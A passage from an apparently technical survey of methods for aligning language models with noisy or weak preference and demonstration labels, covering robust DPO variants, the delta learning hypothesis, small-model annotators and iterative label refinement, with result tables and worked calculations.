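Much of the later work on noisy preferences still assumes that labels are flipped at random. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes rDPO and related smoothed losses this way, and points out that other methods still do too little to account for pairs in which neither answer is really better. Losses like rDPO also require the developer to guess the flip rate, and the published guidance conflicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5–20% covers most real annotation, while *PORT* (2026) repeats Gao and colleagues' estimate of 20–40%. Correcting for noise that isn't there can hurt performance. In one task in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), ordinary DPO beat the robust losses on clean data and fell behind the paper's own robust loss only as the noise increased.

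Some newer methods let the error rate vary with the answer, which brings them closer to the problem that Ye and colleagues studied. One of them, FA-DPO by Xu and colleagues, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. To test it, they built a rule that computes a flip probability from features of the pair, such as the lengths of its answers, and flipped every label whose probability reached 80%. They adjusted the rule to flip a chosen share of the dataset. These errors were systematic, because pairs with certain features always got the wrong label.

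The table shows how often the trained models' implicit rewards ranked a clean test pair correctly on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated answers.

| Loss | Pythia-1B, no added flips | Pythia-1B, 20% flipped | Pythia-1B, 40% flipped | Llama 3.1 8B, 20% flipped | Llama 3.1 8B, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 75.2% | 65.7% |
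| rDPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 78.8% | 78.9% |

At 40% flips, cDPO and rDPO were little or no better than ordinary DPO, as in Ye and colleagues' experiment, while FA-DPO lost almost nothing. The quality of the models' own answers changed less regularly. Another language model judged that Pythia-1B trained with ordinary DPO beat its SFT version 67% of the time without added flips, 56% with 20% flips and 64% with 40%. A model that can barely rank pairs may apparently still write better answers than it did before DPO. With Llama 3.1 8B and 40% flips, FA-DPO's win rate was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for ordinary DPO.

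The test suited FA-DPO well because the errors followed a simple rule of the general kind the method looks for. Xu and colleagues did make the task harder when they added flips, by letting the method use only the lengths of the answers. But a proof's length doesn't reveal that a judge missed a subtle mistake in it, so a method that looks for signs of error in length would have little evidence to use.

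*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds outside information in the form of a small set of labels that the developer trusts. The labels mark single answers as good or bad, so the method doesn't yet apply to comparisons. A small network estimates two error rates for each answer: the chance that it would be marked bad if it were good, and the chance that it would be marked good if it were bad. The network learns these rates by adjusting the noisy labels until they match the trusted labels for similar answers. The method then trains the reward model with a corrected loss similar to rDPO's, but with different error rates for each answer.

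Pan and colleagues tested their correction on data in which 5% of the labels were clean, and the chance that each of the others was flipped depended on the score another reward model gave the answer. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels the trained reward model explained. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, this share was 65% without the correction and 80% with it. Using a single average error rate instead of separate ones reduced the share to 69%, so most of the benefit came from knowing which labels were likely to be wrong.

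They then used these reward models to train language models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with the best earlier method, and 0.794 with the corrected reward model. This is some evidence that correcting for uneven noise also helps when training uses a separate reward model. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained entirely on clean labels, which would show how much of the damage from noise remained after correction.

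The simulated errors are only partly systematic, because their rate depends on the answer but chance decides each flip. The theory behind the correction requires the two error rates for any answer to add up to less than one, so a good answer must be more likely than a bad one to get a good mark. A judge who marks down plain correct proofs and approves fluent wrong ones could violate this condition. The trusted labels could reveal such a judge, but a developer may be unable to get them for a task that people can't judge reliably.

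## Experiments in which weak comparisons still help

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, a weak judge chose between two answers by the same student, and training on its choices barely helped. A developer can do without such a judge by taking the two answers from different sources, one of which is usually better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that pairs like this can improve a model even when both answers are worse than what it already writes.

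### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

According to the delta learning hypothesis, training on pairs of answers can teach a language model to write better answers than the preferred ones, even when the preferred answers are no better than the model's own and SFT on them doesn't help. Similarly, a strong tennis player who watches two beginners, and knows which of them usually wins, can notice what the better one does differently and do more of it.

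Geng and colleagues first tested this on UltraFeedback, the collection of rated answers. They removed every answer by a model that ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots. They trained two Llama models on the rest, using either SFT on the preferred answers or DPO on the pairs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
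|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT made both students worse because it taught them to imitate weaker models. DPO used the same preferred answers and produced a small gain. Although the answers in this dataset are weak, the comparisons are not, because GPT-4 made them.

The next experiment replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, and the researchers trained it on answers with only two or three.

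| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

The student trained to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two went far beyond both and turned nearly every word into a heading. This is strong evidence that DPO can push a model further in a direction than either answer in a pair goes. But the pairs contain no information about when to stop, and DPO could exaggerate an unwanted difference just as easily.

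Geng and colleagues then tested differences in quality again. The student, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the preferred answers to 50,000 prompts, and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones, so no preferred answer could be better than what the student already wrote. DPO raised the student's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. These changes are small, but they depend on which answer in each pair is preferred, so they don't come from some general benefit of DPO.

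### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The largest test used the Tülu 3 pipeline. Its developers collected answers to 271,000 prompts from many models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B student, which had already undergone SFT, but had one small model write every preferred answer and an even smaller one write every rejected answer. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of using a judge.

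| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student's average on 11 benchmarks | Student's GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | 76.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4% |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 | 84.2% |

The best dataset of small models' pairs performed as well as the original. The same was true for a second student model, OLMo 2 7B, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the small models' pairs and to 54.8 with its developers' data.

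However, Qwen 2.5 3B, which was about as good as the student on average, scored about twice as high on MATH, a set of competition problems (63.1% against 31.2%). The student's improvement to 42.6% on MATH may therefore come partly from ordinary learning from a better model. The clearest case of learning from weaker answers is Qwen 2.5 1.5B on GSM8K. It solved 66.2% of the problems, ten points fewer than the student, but its pairs still helped the student improve by almost four points.

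To find out which pairs work, Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu student on each of the 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the gap between the two models' average ratings until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered less, and once they were about as good as the student's own, better ones added little. But when the preferred answers came from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the student, the pairs helped less than expected from their gap.

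The preferred answer can therefore be somewhat worse than the student's own, but not far worse. This limits the method if students keep improving and their supervisors don't, because adding an even worse answer won't fully make up for a preferred answer that is too weak.

Improving the preferred answer doesn't guarantee a gain either. The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model. During this training, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

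### A proof for a simpler kind of model

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a classifier that answers yes or no depending on which side of a plane an input falls. Each classifier is described by a direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let α be the cosine of that angle, with subscripts 0 for the student, *c* for the better teacher and *r* for the weaker teacher. Let *e* be the part of each classifier's direction perpendicular to the correct one, which represents its errors.

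Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's. When the two labels agree, the effects cancel. On average, each update moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's, and this initially improves the student if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle \;>\; 0$$

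The first term is positive whenever the better teacher is more accurate than the weaker one, even if the student is more accurate than both. The second term measures whether the student's errors resemble the better teacher's more than the weaker teacher's. Errors that both teachers make equally cancel out. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the second term is usually tiny. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of such teacher pairs will help if there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

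The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, correct answers that a plane can separate perfectly, and a simplified loss without a KL penalty. It also requires training to stop in time. In the example above, if all three models' errors are unrelated, the best stopping point raises the student's accuracy only from 80% to 80.2%. Training forever would reduce it to 57%, lower than either teacher's.

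The assumption that errors are unrelated matters even more. Suppose only the better teacher's errors point partly in the same direction as the student's. In the same example, a cosine of just over 0.25 between its errors and the student's is enough to make training harmful from the first step. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may well share errors to this extent.

### Adoption and a recent challenge

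At least one major open model has since been trained with the method. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a preference dataset that combines pairs ordered by model size with pairs judged by a GPT model. The two kinds of pairs improved different skills, and using both worked best. Using better models to write the judged answers didn't help until the developers widened the gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

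However, Olmo 3 doesn't test whether weak preferred answers are good enough. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the original pairs prefer answers from Qwen3 32B over answers from Qwen3 0.6B, and Qwen3 32B is much larger than the 7B version of Olmo 3. The paper also found that such pairs can make a student more sycophantic even when their content is neutral.

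Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, offer a general explanation for side effects like this. If the same two models write every pair, any habit that differs between them helps to predict which answer is preferred. Suppose the larger model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share *p_c* of its answers and the smaller model in a share *p_r*. Guessing the preferred answer from that feature alone then succeeds with probability

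$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose a stylistic habit appears in 80% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones. If we guess that the response with the habit is the preferred one, and flip a coin when both or neither have it, we will be right 75% of the time, and collecting more pairs won't change that. The student model can therefore lower the DPO loss by learning the habit instead of what makes a response better.

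Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models had written the answers and a language model had judged them. They then made new versions of the dataset, each with answers rewritten by a single pair of models. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the rewritten versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models also improved when trained on the original data. When trained on the version with answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, three of them got worse, and the other three stayed the same or improved much less.

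The data showed clear signs of shortcuts. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of pairs. In one pairing, formatting alone separated preferred from rejected answers to GSM8K problems almost perfectly. During training, the students learned to rank single-pair data far more accurately than the original data, but their benchmark results didn't improve correspondingly.

The researchers then drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark score, without using a judge. This did better than single pairs for three of the four students tested, but remained well below the judged data. This result supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they never removed the stylistic differences directly. Their results also conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched judged data with a single pair on OLMo 2 7B. The two studies used different students, different models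 to write the answers and different training settings, and neither establishes which of these differences matters. For now, it seems that single pairs can work very well, but not reliably across students.

### Small models as annotators

Another line of research uses a very small model as the judge. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) finetuned OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on half of Anthropic's human comparisons and used it to label the other half. They then trained students of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on those labels. For comparison, they trained identical students on the human labels for the same pairs. They trained each student with SFT on the preferred replies and then with DPO.

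The main test was the average score from a gold reward model. Students trained on the small model's labels scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than those trained on human labels, on a scale where the 1.3B student scored about 2.2 before finetuning. This advantage may be noise. Over five random splits of the data, the 1.3B student averaged 4.81 with the small model's labels and 4.67 with human ones, and scores varied between splits by at least as much as this difference. GPT-4 also compared the two kinds of student on 100 prompts, and each won about half the time. The small model's labels therefore seem to have worked as well as human ones, but there is little evidence that they worked better.

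Even matching it is surprising, because the small model agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time. But most disagreements were over replies of similar quality. Where the labels differed, the gold model agreed with the small model in 44.3% of cases and with people in the rest. By the gold model's standard, replacing the human labels with the small model's therefore added only about four or five errors per hundred labels.

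Tao and Li even trained a student solely on pairs where the small model's preferences contradicted people's, and its score still rose from 2.2 before finetuning to 4.01. This gain includes the benefit of SFT, so it doesn't show that reversed comparisons are useful. The replies that the small model preferred in these pairs had an average gold score of 5.17, so imitating them would have been enough to improve the student.

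The evaluation may also miss the same errors as the annotator. The gold model learned from preference data too, and neither it nor GPT-4 had an answer key. In one example, a user asked which vegetables are healthiest. The human annotator chose a clarifying question, while the small model chose a reply naming kale and broccoli. The gold model also preferred that reply, as many users would, but it might also have given a high score to a fluent list containing false claims. Two other gold models gave similar results, so a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation, but all three could share a bias.

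GPT-4 as the annotator led to a slightly lower score than the 125-million-parameter model, 4.52 against 4.84. GPT-4 had only a prompt, whereas the small model had been trained on the crowdworkers' choices. The score may depend more on familiarity with the preferences in this dataset than on good judgement.

### Giving confident labels more weight

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, extend this approach by giving each comparison a weight. Their small annotator gives both answers a score *s*, and the weight depends on the difference:

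$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

Confidence-weighted preference optimization multiplies the loss for each pair by a weight that depends on how much the pair's two scores differ. A pair with equal scores has a weight of zero and no effect on training. The weight is 0.46 when the scores differ by one point and 0.91 when they differ by three. The method works with DPO or its variants.

The annotator models had at most 500 million parameters and learned from 30% of the human labels. Afzali and colleagues measured how often a gold reward model scored the trained student's answer above that of its SFT version. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen2.5 7B won 70.6% of these comparisons when trained on weighted labels from the small annotator and 65.1% when trained on all the human labels. For OPT-1.3B, the figures were 68.8% and 66.4%.

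This measure has another weakness. The SFT versions were also trained on answers chosen by either the annotator or people, and a student with a worse starting point can improve on it more easily. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the two trained Qwen2.5 7B students directly. This comparison still relied on the gold model, which preferred the student trained with weighted labels more than half the time on all four sets.

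Weighting reduces the influence of close pairs but, like filtering, can't correct errors an annotator is confident about. In one pair about avoiding taxes, the annotator gave a weight of 0.9999 to its preference for "You can download it from your browser" over another irrelevant reply, but the human labeler chose the other reply.

The benefit was also smaller for larger students. On Anthropic's data, weighting improved on human labels by 9.9 percentage points for a 1.5B Qwen student but only 1.8 points for a 14B one. Afzali and colleagues point out that this might be because a larger student's SFT version leaves less room for improvement. The smaller gain is still a reason to be careful about applying the result to much stronger students.

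### Why these results may not contradict the failures of DPO

Ye and colleagues' students gained little or nothing from DPO with a weak judge, yet the students in these studies usually gained something. The experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | Ye and colleagues | Geng and colleagues' 8B recipe | Tao and Li, Afzali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What decides the order | A small model's judgement | Which model is larger | A small model's judgement |
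| Gap between the answers | None on average before judging | One writer is better on average | Varies from pair to pair |
| Who wrote the answers | The student | Two other models | Mostly other models, in existing datasets |
| Student's earlier training | SFT on a small model's flawed answers | SFT on data from strong sources | SFT on preferred answers from the dataset |
| Main test | Correct answers on most tasks | Average over benchmarks | Gold reward model or GPT-4 |

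None of these papers varies all five factors in a single experiment, so the following explanation is an interpretation.

The gap probably isn't large enough to explain the difference. Suppose a student solves a third of its problems and writes two answers to each. Exactly one answer will be right in 44% of pairs. If a judge picks the right one in 60% of those, the preferred answers will be correct about 9 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. The corresponding gap between Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B on GSM8K is 11.5 points, not much larger, yet their pairs worked well.

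The kind of error may matter more. Ye and colleagues suspected that their judge made systematic errors. Ordering answers by model size ignores their content, so it favours a particular mistake only if the larger model makes that mistake more often than the smaller one. Curci and colleagues found that this method has systematic errors of its own, but these may concern style more than correctness.

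Afzali and colleagues provide more direct evidence that it matters who wrote the answers. They also let their students write new answers during training and had the small annotator label them, which gave substantially worse results than using a dedicated reward model. They attribute this to the difference between these answers and the ones the annotator had learned from. Ye and colleagues' judge may have had the same problem.

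Earlier training affects how much DPO has to change the student. The Tülu student had no flawed solutions to unlearn, so it may have avoided the dilemma over β that held back Ye and colleagues' students. Tao and Li's students did best with small values of β, whether the labels came from people or from the small model. Either their comparisons were reliable enough for small values to work, or the gold model did not detect the damage.

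The choice of tests can't fully explain the Tülu student's improvement. About a third of its total gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and may reward style, but the student also improved on GSM8K and MATH, which have answer keys. The experiments with small annotators used tests without answer keys, so it remains unclear whether those students became more accurate or just more appealing.

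A more decisive experiment would take Ye and colleagues' student after its flawed SFT and train it to prefer its supervisor's answers to those of an even smaller model. If that worked, the judge would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. If it didn't, the flawed demonstrations or the supervisor's low quality would be more plausible causes.

Human supervisors could create similar pairs without judging two finished answers. Geng and colleagues suggest damaging existing answers, or asking people to make small edits to a weak model's answers. An editor wouldn't need to write a perfect answer, but would still have to know that each edit was an improvement.

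## Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

DPO leaves the flawed demonstrations unchanged and is meant to undo their effect on the student. Ye and colleagues also tried using the same weak comparisons to correct the demonstrations. In iterative label refinement (ILR), which uses only SFT for training, the supervisor chooses between each existing demonstration and a new answer written by a model, and a fresh student then learns from the chosen answers.

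### How a round of ILR works

Each round starts with a set of prompts and their current demonstrations:

1. Split the dataset into two halves.
2. Finetune one copy of the pretrained model on each half.
3. Have each copy write one new answer, the proposal, for every prompt in the half it didn't train on.
4. Ask the supervisor to choose between the proposal and the current demonstration.
5. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to a share α of the dataset. If the supervisor preferred more proposals than that, use the ones it was most confident about.
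6. Finetune the original pretrained model on the whole updated dataset.

In the simulations, α was 15%, and the judge considered only pairs of responses that clearly differed. For school mathematics, the two responses had to give different final numbers, and for database questions, their queries had to return different results. For SaferPaca, the researchers kept the half of the pairs whose texts were least alike.

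Splitting the data in half matters because a model tends to repeat the demonstrations it trained on, including their mistakes. Ye and colleagues' students had also outperformed their supervisors on new prompts, so each model has to write proposals for prompts it didn't train on. The drawback is that each model learns from only half the data.

ILR avoids the dilemma over β by retraining from the pretrained model. DPO starts from a student that has already learned the flawed demonstrations, and β limits how far it can move away from them. ILR discards that student, so the next one has nothing to unlearn and needs no such limit.

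With a small β, DPO could concentrate on whatever the judge overrated, but ILR limits how much overrated answers can spread in one round. Suppose a persuasive kind of wrong answer makes up 2% of the demonstrations and 4% of the proposals. Even if the judge chooses it every time, it can make up at most 6% of the updated dataset. This limit weakens over several rounds, since the next proposals come from models trained on the updated data.

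Ye and colleagues found that ILR students were much further from the original SFT model than DPO students, even after one round. Distance alone is weak evidence of progress, because any retrained model will differ somewhat from the old one. But with oracle comparisons and the same amount of feedback, ILR also improved accuracy more than DPO.

### A worked example

Suppose 400 of 1,000 demonstrations are correct, and each proposal has a 50% chance of being correct, whether or not the demonstration is. The judge picks the correct answer in 65% of the pairs where exactly one is correct. For now, there is no cap on replacements.

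| Demonstration | Proposal | Pairs | Correct after the judge chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 200 | 200 |
| Correct | Wrong | 200 | 130 |
| Wrong | Correct | 300 | 195 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 300 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 525 |

The dataset gains 195 correct demonstrations and loses 70. A judge who flips a coin would still leave 450 correct, because the proposals are better than the demonstrations on average. In general, if a share *p* of the demonstrations and a share *q* of the proposals are correct, the judge's break-even accuracy is

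$$a^* = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}$$

which is 40% in the example. Ye and colleagues write that the data will improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. That is the exact threshold when demonstrations and proposals are equally good, and it is stricter than necessary when the proposals are better.

However, a developer who ignored the judge and accepted every proposal would have 500 correct demonstrations, so breaking even is not enough. In this example, the judge is useful only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

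Further rounds bring smaller gains. If the proposals stay at 50% and the judge at 65%, the demonstrations improve until

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where *a* is the judge's accuracy. In words, the odds that a demonstration is correct settle at the odds for a proposal multiplied by the odds for a judgement. Here, that means 65% of the demonstrations end up correct. Better demonstrations should also lead to better proposals, which would raise this limit.

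### What the example assumes away

Real proposals are more likely to be wrong where the demonstrations are wrong, since some problems are harder and the models that write the proposals learned from demonstrations with similar mistakes. Suppose half the proposals are still correct, but the correct ones include 280 of the 400 for prompts with a correct demonstration and only 220 of the 600 for prompts with a wrong one. The judge's choice now matters in 340 pairs instead of 500, and the same 65% accuracy leaves 501 correct demonstrations instead of 525, almost the same as the 500 the developer would get by accepting every proposal.

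In the example, the judge is also equally accurate on every kind of pair. Suppose instead that the proposals read well, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 80% of the incorrect ones. If errors are independent, this leaves 480 correct demonstrations, which is more than the original 400 but fewer than accepting every proposal without a judge would leave.

Persuasive errors do further harm in the 300 pairs where both answers are wrong. The judge's choice there doesn't change the number of correct demonstrations, but it affects which mistakes stay in the dataset. If the judge always keeps the more convincing answer, the remaining mistakes will become more alike, and Burns and colleagues found that students recover less when errors are easy to imitate. A model trained on the repaired dataset can therefore perform worse, even though more of the demonstrations are correct.

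The cap slows the repair of the demonstrations. Suppose the judge considers only pairs with different answers, no two wrong answers match, and the judge picks either answer equally often when both are wrong. In the original example, it would then accept 415 proposals, but with α at 15%, only 150 of these can enter the dataset. If the judge's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, those 150 would bring a net gain of 45 correct demonstrations, compared with 125 without the cap. The gain would be larger if the judge were right more often when it was confident, which is the pattern the cap is meant to exploit.

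### Results in the simulations

The published figures for individual rounds come from GSM8K, with a 2B supervisor and a 7B student. Ye and colleagues also tested two versions of DPO with parts of ILR added. In the first, the judge compares answers from two models trained on separate halves of the data. In the second, the judge compares the student's answers with the original demonstrations.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
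|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO with answers from two half-data models | 36.2% | 35.6% | 34.6% | 33.4% |
| DPO comparing answers with demonstrations | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Every version of DPO declined after the first round, while ILR improved until the third and finished almost four points ahead of ordinary DPO. The two hybrids, which used ILR's sources of answers but applied the judge's choices through DPO, did little better than ordinary DPO. This suggests that ILR's advantage comes mainly from correcting the demonstrations and retraining.

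Still, ILR closed only a small part of the gap to a student trained on correct demonstrations. It is also unclear how a developer without an answer key would know to stop at the third round. The drop of 0.6 points afterwards may be partly noise, though, because Ye and colleagues give an uncertainty of about 0.3 points for the first round of DPO in this setting.

ILR also outperformed DPO in the other three settings: GSM8K with a 7B supervisor and a 70B student, the database questions in BIRD, and SaferPaca. Ye and colleagues show these results only in charts. Both methods' scores fall within about six percentage points of each other for the larger GSM8K pair and about eight for each of the other two settings, so these gains were also modest.

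On GSM8K, the larger student gained more from ILR than the smaller one. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the method may remain effective as models become more capable. This evidence is weak, because it comes from two pairs of models and the larger student also had a larger supervisor. Human supervisors would not become more capable along with the models they supervise.

The accuracy of the demonstrations rose steadily over the rounds, even with the weak judge. With oracle comparisons it rose much further, approaching or exceeding the accuracy of a model trained on correct demonstrations. An oracle never loses a correct demonstration and accepts every correct proposal, at least until it reaches the cap, so repeated rounds keep adding correct answers. Better judging can therefore help a lot even when the original demonstrations are poor.

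The simulation may have made the weak judge's task easier. The judge had learned to reject answers from partly trained versions of the small model that wrote the flawed demonstrations. If it detected that model's style, it would have favored the students' proposals, which were usually better. The effect may be slight, because the students had learned to imitate the small model. A human judge would not have this bias, and might well have the opposite bias, trusting answers written by people.

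Ye and colleagues chose α by comparing 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% on GSM8K. At 5%, the demonstrations improved too slowly. At the three larger values, the demonstrations reached similar accuracy, but the students' scores fluctuated more when α was large. They then used 15% in all the simulations, and it worked fairly well on tasks where they hadn't tuned it.

### Replacement without comparisons

Ye and colleagues tested whether the judge is still needed if students write better answers than their supervisors. In every round, they replaced a share α of the demonstrations with proposals, without asking a judge which was better. The students' performance fell in all four settings.

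This is hard to reconcile with the worked example, where accepting every proposal raises the number of correct demonstrations from 400 to 500. Ye and colleagues suggest that the cause could be model collapse, in which models get worse when they train on the unfiltered output of other models, but they didn't test this explanation.

The experiments with flawed demonstrations suggest another possibility. A student improves on its supervisor partly by averaging out mistakes that it can't predict. The student's proposals contain its own kinds of mistakes, which another copy of the same model should learn easily. Each replacement could then make the dataset slightly more accurate while removing some of the disagreement that helped the student. A weak judge would counteract this by rejecting some of these mistakes. A researcher could test this explanation by replacing demonstrations without a judge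 and measuring the accuracy of both the demonstrations and the students. If the demonstrations got better while the students got worse, the pattern of mistakes would be a likely cause.

### A theoretical limit on refinement

Showing a strong model some of a weak model's answers and asking it for better ones also has a mathematical limitation. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove that, under their assumptions, such methods leave some error however many weak answers there are.

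In their theory, a model first infers which "concept" a prompt calls for, such as a particular persona or task, and then answers accordingly. The untrained strong model already has every concept it needs but uses them in the wrong proportions, much as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis suggests.

Let *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*) be the strong model's distribution of answers to prompt *x* under concept *k*, and let *q*(*k* | *x*) be the ideal proportions of the concepts. The refined answers then follow

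$$q_{\text{re}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\,\hat{q}(k \mid x), \qquad \hat{q}(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\,P(k \mid x, k')$$

where *P*(*k* | *x*, *k′*) is the probability that the strong model infers concept *k* from weak answers that were produced under concept *k′*. If it sometimes infers the wrong one, the proportions in the refined data will generally be wrong too.

For example, suppose the strong model can solve problems carefully, with 90% accuracy, or carelessly, with 30% accuracy. The weak answers are all attempts at careful work, but contain so many slips that the strong model treats them as careless 20% of the time. Its refined answers will then be right 78% of the time instead of 90%. Collecting more refined answers in the same way would estimate the 78% more precisely but not raise it.

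In a version where the strong model corrects one weak answer at a time, the error shrinks rapidly if weak answers under the right concept look very different from weak answers under any other concept. The error can be large if the strong model is wrong about how the weak model answers under the right concept.

Somerstep and colleagues prove a similar limit for training directly on weak answers, then describe a procedure that avoids both limits. It identifies the concepts separately in the strong model's data and in the weak data, and matches them. It then combines the strong model's way of answering under each concept, weighting the concepts by their proportions in the weak data. This works only if the concepts are distinct enough to identify and match, and the researchers say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

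The researchers did try it on a simpler task, teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from the answers of four smaller models. The starting model was a mixture of a desirable and an undesirable persona. Training directly on the weak answers made the student less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but taught it only part of the persona. In the third method, the researchers grouped the strong model's own answers into clusters and finetuned it on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The student learned the persona and lost no accuracy. The two personas were clearly different, which made clustering easier, so the result is weak evidence about whether clusters could separate sound proofs from unsound ones.

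The GSM8K test is closer to Ye and colleagues' work. Three small models, finetuned on correct solutions, generated the weak answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the student. GPT-4o checked both the reasoning and the final answer. Refinement worked better than training directly on the weak answers, but not as well as training on GPT-4o's solutions. Some of the remaining gap may be unrelated to the theory, because GPT-4o's solutions could teach the student things it didn't already know.

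The limit applies only partly to ILR. ILR's proposals come from models finetuned on the flawed demonstrations, so the result about direct training is more relevant. But the theory doesn't include a judge, whose choices add information. In the example with careful and careless solutions, a judge with 65% accuracy could in principle raise the share of correct demonstrations from 78% to about 87% over repeated rounds, if its errors were independent of the model's. The oracle experiment shows that good comparisons can raise the quality of ILR's demonstrations well above that of its first proposals. If the judge confuses the same concepts as the strong model, however, comparisons won't remove the remaining error.

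### Filtering and rejection sampling

ILR is one of several ways to improve a dataset with an imperfect judge. The simplest is to filter out demonstrations that seem wrong. Another is rejection sampling, in which a model generates new answers to each prompt and the developer finetunes on those the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge who looks at one answer at a time accepts 65% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones. Filtering the 1,000 demonstrations in the worked example would leave 470, of which 55% are correct. That is a slightly higher share than in the dataset after one round of ILR without a cap, but the filtered dataset would be less than half the size and would probably contain fewer hard prompts.

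Rejection sampling looks better still if the model has a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly. If it wrote new answers to each prompt until the judge accepted one, 65% of the accepted answers would be correct, a level that ILR approaches only after many rounds. But on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, only 9% of the accepted answers would be correct. Taking the highest-scoring of many answers would also make it more likely that the chosen answer contains a mistake that the judge scores highly.

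Unlike rejection sampling, ILR keeps the old demonstration unless the judge prefers the model's answer. This matters most when a person has solved a problem that the model can't, because the correct solution can stay in the dataset. The judge also compares two answers instead of assessing one in isolation, which may be easier. Ye and colleagues compared ILR with versions of DPO, but not with rejection sampling or with filtering by the weak judge, so it's unclear whether these advantages make up for ILR's slower progress.

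A developer can also choose between two sources of labels without asking a judge about each answer. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model knows the answer to a question. If the classifier predicts that it does, the student trains on the strong model's own answer. Otherwise, the student trains on a weak label, first adjusted to agree better with the labels of similar questions. The classifier resembles the trust functions of Uzunoğlu and colleagues, but it assesses the strong model's knowledge instead of the weak model's labels. In one set of experiments with Qwen models, the small supervisor was right about 79–84% of the time, so the task was much easier than repairing demonstrations that are mostly wrong.

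*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) introduces a method that repeatedly corrects a language model's labels for classification tasks. Despite its similar name, the method is not a version of ILR, and it doesn't ask a supervisor to compare answers. Asano and colleagues developed it because models that assess their own output tend to be biased and overconfident, especially on subjects where their knowledge is limited. A later version of the paper extends the method to safety training and tasks with written answers.

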